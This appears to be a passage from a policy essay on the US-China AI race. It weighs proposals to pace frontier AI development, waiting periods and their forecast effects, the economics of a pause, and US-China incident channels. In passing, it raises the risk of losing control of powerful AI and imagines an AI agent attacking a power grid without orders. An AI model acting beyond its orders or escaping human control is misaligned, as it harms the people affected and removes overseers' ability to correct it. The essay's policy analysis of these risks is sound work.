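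In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. He also asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. If they might lose control of it, a payoff of 100 for winning is too high, and the losses would extend beyond one country.

The probability p also depends partly on the strategy chosen, because if a threshold exists, a sprint brings it closer and leaves less time to prepare. Officials therefore cannot treat p as fixed when they decide. The payoff numbers also leave unclear how bad the bad outcomes are. A payoff of 20 could stand for slower growth or for submission to a rival, and a government would accept very different risks to avoid each.

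The table favors the hedge because its invented payoffs give a partial effort most of the benefit of a full one. If the hedge's payoff were only 50 in both cases, it would never be the best choice. The payoff could be that low if a threshold arrived too suddenly for spare sites and electricity to help, or if splitting the effort left the country with mediocre models and slow adoption. Whether a hedge is worth having depends on how long it would take to turn it into a sprint.

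### Pacing as a test case

The debate over "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up, is a practical test of these ideas. If a threshold is near, a leader that slows down could lose the race outright. In a long contest, it would lose some of its lead but may be able to regain it.

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, rather than to start one immediately, because each company and country was under intense pressure not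 to slow down alone.

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could catch up. The four largest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law by early December, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

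On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still rejected a full pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

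Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

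The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median of only 2 to 3 days for the six-week training delay, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is so much shorter than six weeks mainly because the rest of the company's research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, then use those methods in the delayed training run.

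Waiting periods would have a larger effect, because they keep each new model out of the research it would otherwise speed up. Lifland gives these median estimates, all very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

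The second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Even then, Lifland considers the delay far too short. He thinks making the risks very small would take many more years of slower progress than the American lead over China allows, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

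David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. He has a point, since a $50 million annual bill would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of Anthropic's current revenue but half the revenue of a company with $100 million in sales. A law that covered only frontier developers would avoid most of this problem, but it would miss dangerous uses of smaller models.

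In September, Sacks had told the companies to slow down on their own if they were worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks opposed an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and preferred product liability to an approval process. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to one that does not. Liability also deters a company only up to what it can pay, and the worst AI accidents could cost more than any company is worth. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

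A related worry is that the leader benefits when everyone slows down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write or enforce the rules, but a weaker objection to the waiting period, which would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model.

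### When a pause is affordable

Anthropic's training delay achieves little and gives up little of the United States' lead over China, because it is short. If it postpones dangerous capabilities by three days, it shortens the lead by at most about three days, or a little over 1 percent of a seven-month lead. The 60- to 90-day wait could reduce the lead much more. If China did not slow down, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between half and about 70 percent of a seven-month lead. If the lead were only four months, little or nothing would remain.

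But China might slow down too. If half of its progress depends on copying American models, a four-month American delay would shorten the US lead by only two months. Mowshowitz reports a similar answer from Amodei, who argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Tighter chip controls could protect the lead during a pause, but they would also make Beijing less willing to believe the pause was meant to reduce a shared danger.

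Even in a threshold race, the leader can pause safely if the pause is shorter than its lead. But nobody knows the lead exactly, and a rival may have a secret model that is better than its public ones. Overestimating the lead by three months could make the leader lose the race.

The same error costs much less in a long contest. Suppose each month of lead is worth $10 billion a year to the United States, and a pause loses two months that it then regains steadily over three years. Its lead is one month shorter on average over those three years, so the pause costs $30 billion. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by more than 3 percentage points. A longer pause may also be justified, provided the leader has the chips and money to recover and uses the time for lasting improvements such as better security or more reliable tests.

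This reasoning favors the United States, which has far more computing power to catch up with. China has less reason to accept a pause that would keep it behind. American officials who want Beijing to join one may have to offer something in return, such as access to safety research or some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Objections to the marathon view

Critics of the marathon view worry that it breeds complacency. Without a deadline, agencies have an excuse to put off starting, and officials who expect slow diffusion may not notice when AI speeds up. Complacency is a real danger because frontier models go out of date so quickly that a country that stopped for two years would lose much of its position. Just Security describes a contest that "has to be won continually", which is closer to what the marathon view requires. Governments can guard against delay by setting deadlines, such as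 requiring a military command to test each important new model within 30 days of its release.

A permanent rivalry is also dangerous in itself. Even a 1 percent yearly chance of war between the United States and China would mean about a 40 percent chance over 50 years. The former White House official Matt Pottinger wants to contain China until its communist government collapses, as the Soviet one did. In the podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl argues that this aim is infeasible and probably reckless, and that pursuing it could lead to a catastrophic war. He would instead compete to protect American security and prosperity, assuming that China is "not going anywhere".

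Kahl's version is safer because it gives Chinese leaders less reason to think they are fighting for survival, though a crisis over Taiwan could still lead to war. A government can expect a long rivalry without wanting to prolong it. If it plans for 50 years of competition, it should care more about a small yearly risk of war, because it expects to face that risk 50 times.

The third objection, that a long contest may still be unsafe, is the hardest to answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies may neglect safety even when neither can win outright. American companies also have reasons to hurry that are unrelated to China. They are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), so the race inside the United States is closer than the race with China. Even if Washington adopted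 the marathon view, those companies would still compete for the same customers and investors.

The marathon view weakens one common argument against safety rules, though it doesn't provide safety by itself. An official who believes that a month's delay could give China global dominance will reject almost any safety rule, while one who expects the rivalry to continue can weigh a rule's drawbacks against the danger it would prevent. Companies would still need laws or binding agreements to make them act on that judgment.

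### Agreements between rivals

Marshall thought rivals in a long competition could still make agreements. Two of the American goals he listed in 1972, making accidental war less likely and slowing the spread of weapons-grade material, are also aims of arms control. Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid an accidental war, so the two countries could agree on that while they went on building missiles.

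The United States and China have made a modest start on cooperating over AI. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference between them is that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

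Rivals can keep an agreement like the incident channel because neither has to give up any capability. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid without orders, Washington would want to explain this before Beijing retaliated. The channel would be useful whether or not a threshold was near. It could still fail, because a government might hide an embarrassing accident or use the channel to lie about a deliberate attack.

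Kahl and Mitre would have the two countries first share information about incidents, then the best methods for safety and control. The countries could also agree to keep models that help design biological weapons away from terrorists, who threaten both. Cooperation has limits, because a method that makes an AI more reliable may also make it a better weapon. Governments could share tests for dangerous behavior more easily than techniques for training stronger models.

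Limits on AI development itself would be much harder to keep. Each government would need to see how the other was using its large data centers, and a company might improve its models through better methods without using more chips. Both sides would also be most tempted to cheat if they thought a large prize was close, since retaliation would come too late. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman have nonetheless proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to VandeHei and Allen. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new level.

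The political conditions are not especially good. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump still agreed to open a channel with China on AI, but Xi's remark does not show that China would accept inspections. Small agreements could at least test whether each side keeps its word before either has to rely on the other for something important.

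### Signs for changing course

A government that hedges needs to decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. Otherwise, officials who favor a sprint will treat each new model as proof of a threshold, and their opponents will dismiss it. Officials could prepare a response to each of the signs below beforehand.

| Sign | Change of course |
|---|---|
| The gap with China keeps growing for a year, although Chinese laboratories have enough chips | Shift money and computing power toward a sprint, and protect laboratories as military sites |
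| AI research speeds up from about twice its earlier pace to four times, with no bottleneck in sight | Require longer waiting periods and seek urgent talks with China |
| Companies keep their best models for their own research | Send government evaluators inside, because public test scores no longer show the real gap |
| Beijing moves scarce chips from many companies to one or two laboratories | Treat a Chinese sprint as likely, and offer talks before matching it |
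| China matches secret American capabilities within months | Put more into adoption and less into being first |
| Faster research stops producing faster progress for a year | Return spare computing power to ordinary users |
| Evaluators can no longer tell whether a new model is safe | Stop training stronger models until they can |

Some of these signs may already be appearing. In November, Allen (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

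The signs can also conflict. Faster research could support a sprint, because it is a reason to expect a threshold, or a pause, because it is a reason to worry about losing control of AI. The better response depends on whether the rival or the technology poses the greater danger. A government with a seven-month lead and models it cannot test should probably worry more about the models than about its rival.

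Marshall's Bayesian approach helps show how much one sign should matter. Suppose officials put the chance that a threshold is near at 30 percent, then see a sign that is three times as likely if it is near as if it is not. The chance rises to about 56 percent, just enough to favor a sprint in the original decision table. With losses from accidents included, the hedge remains better, because a sprint becomes worthwhile only at 85 percent. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 79 percent, which is still too low.
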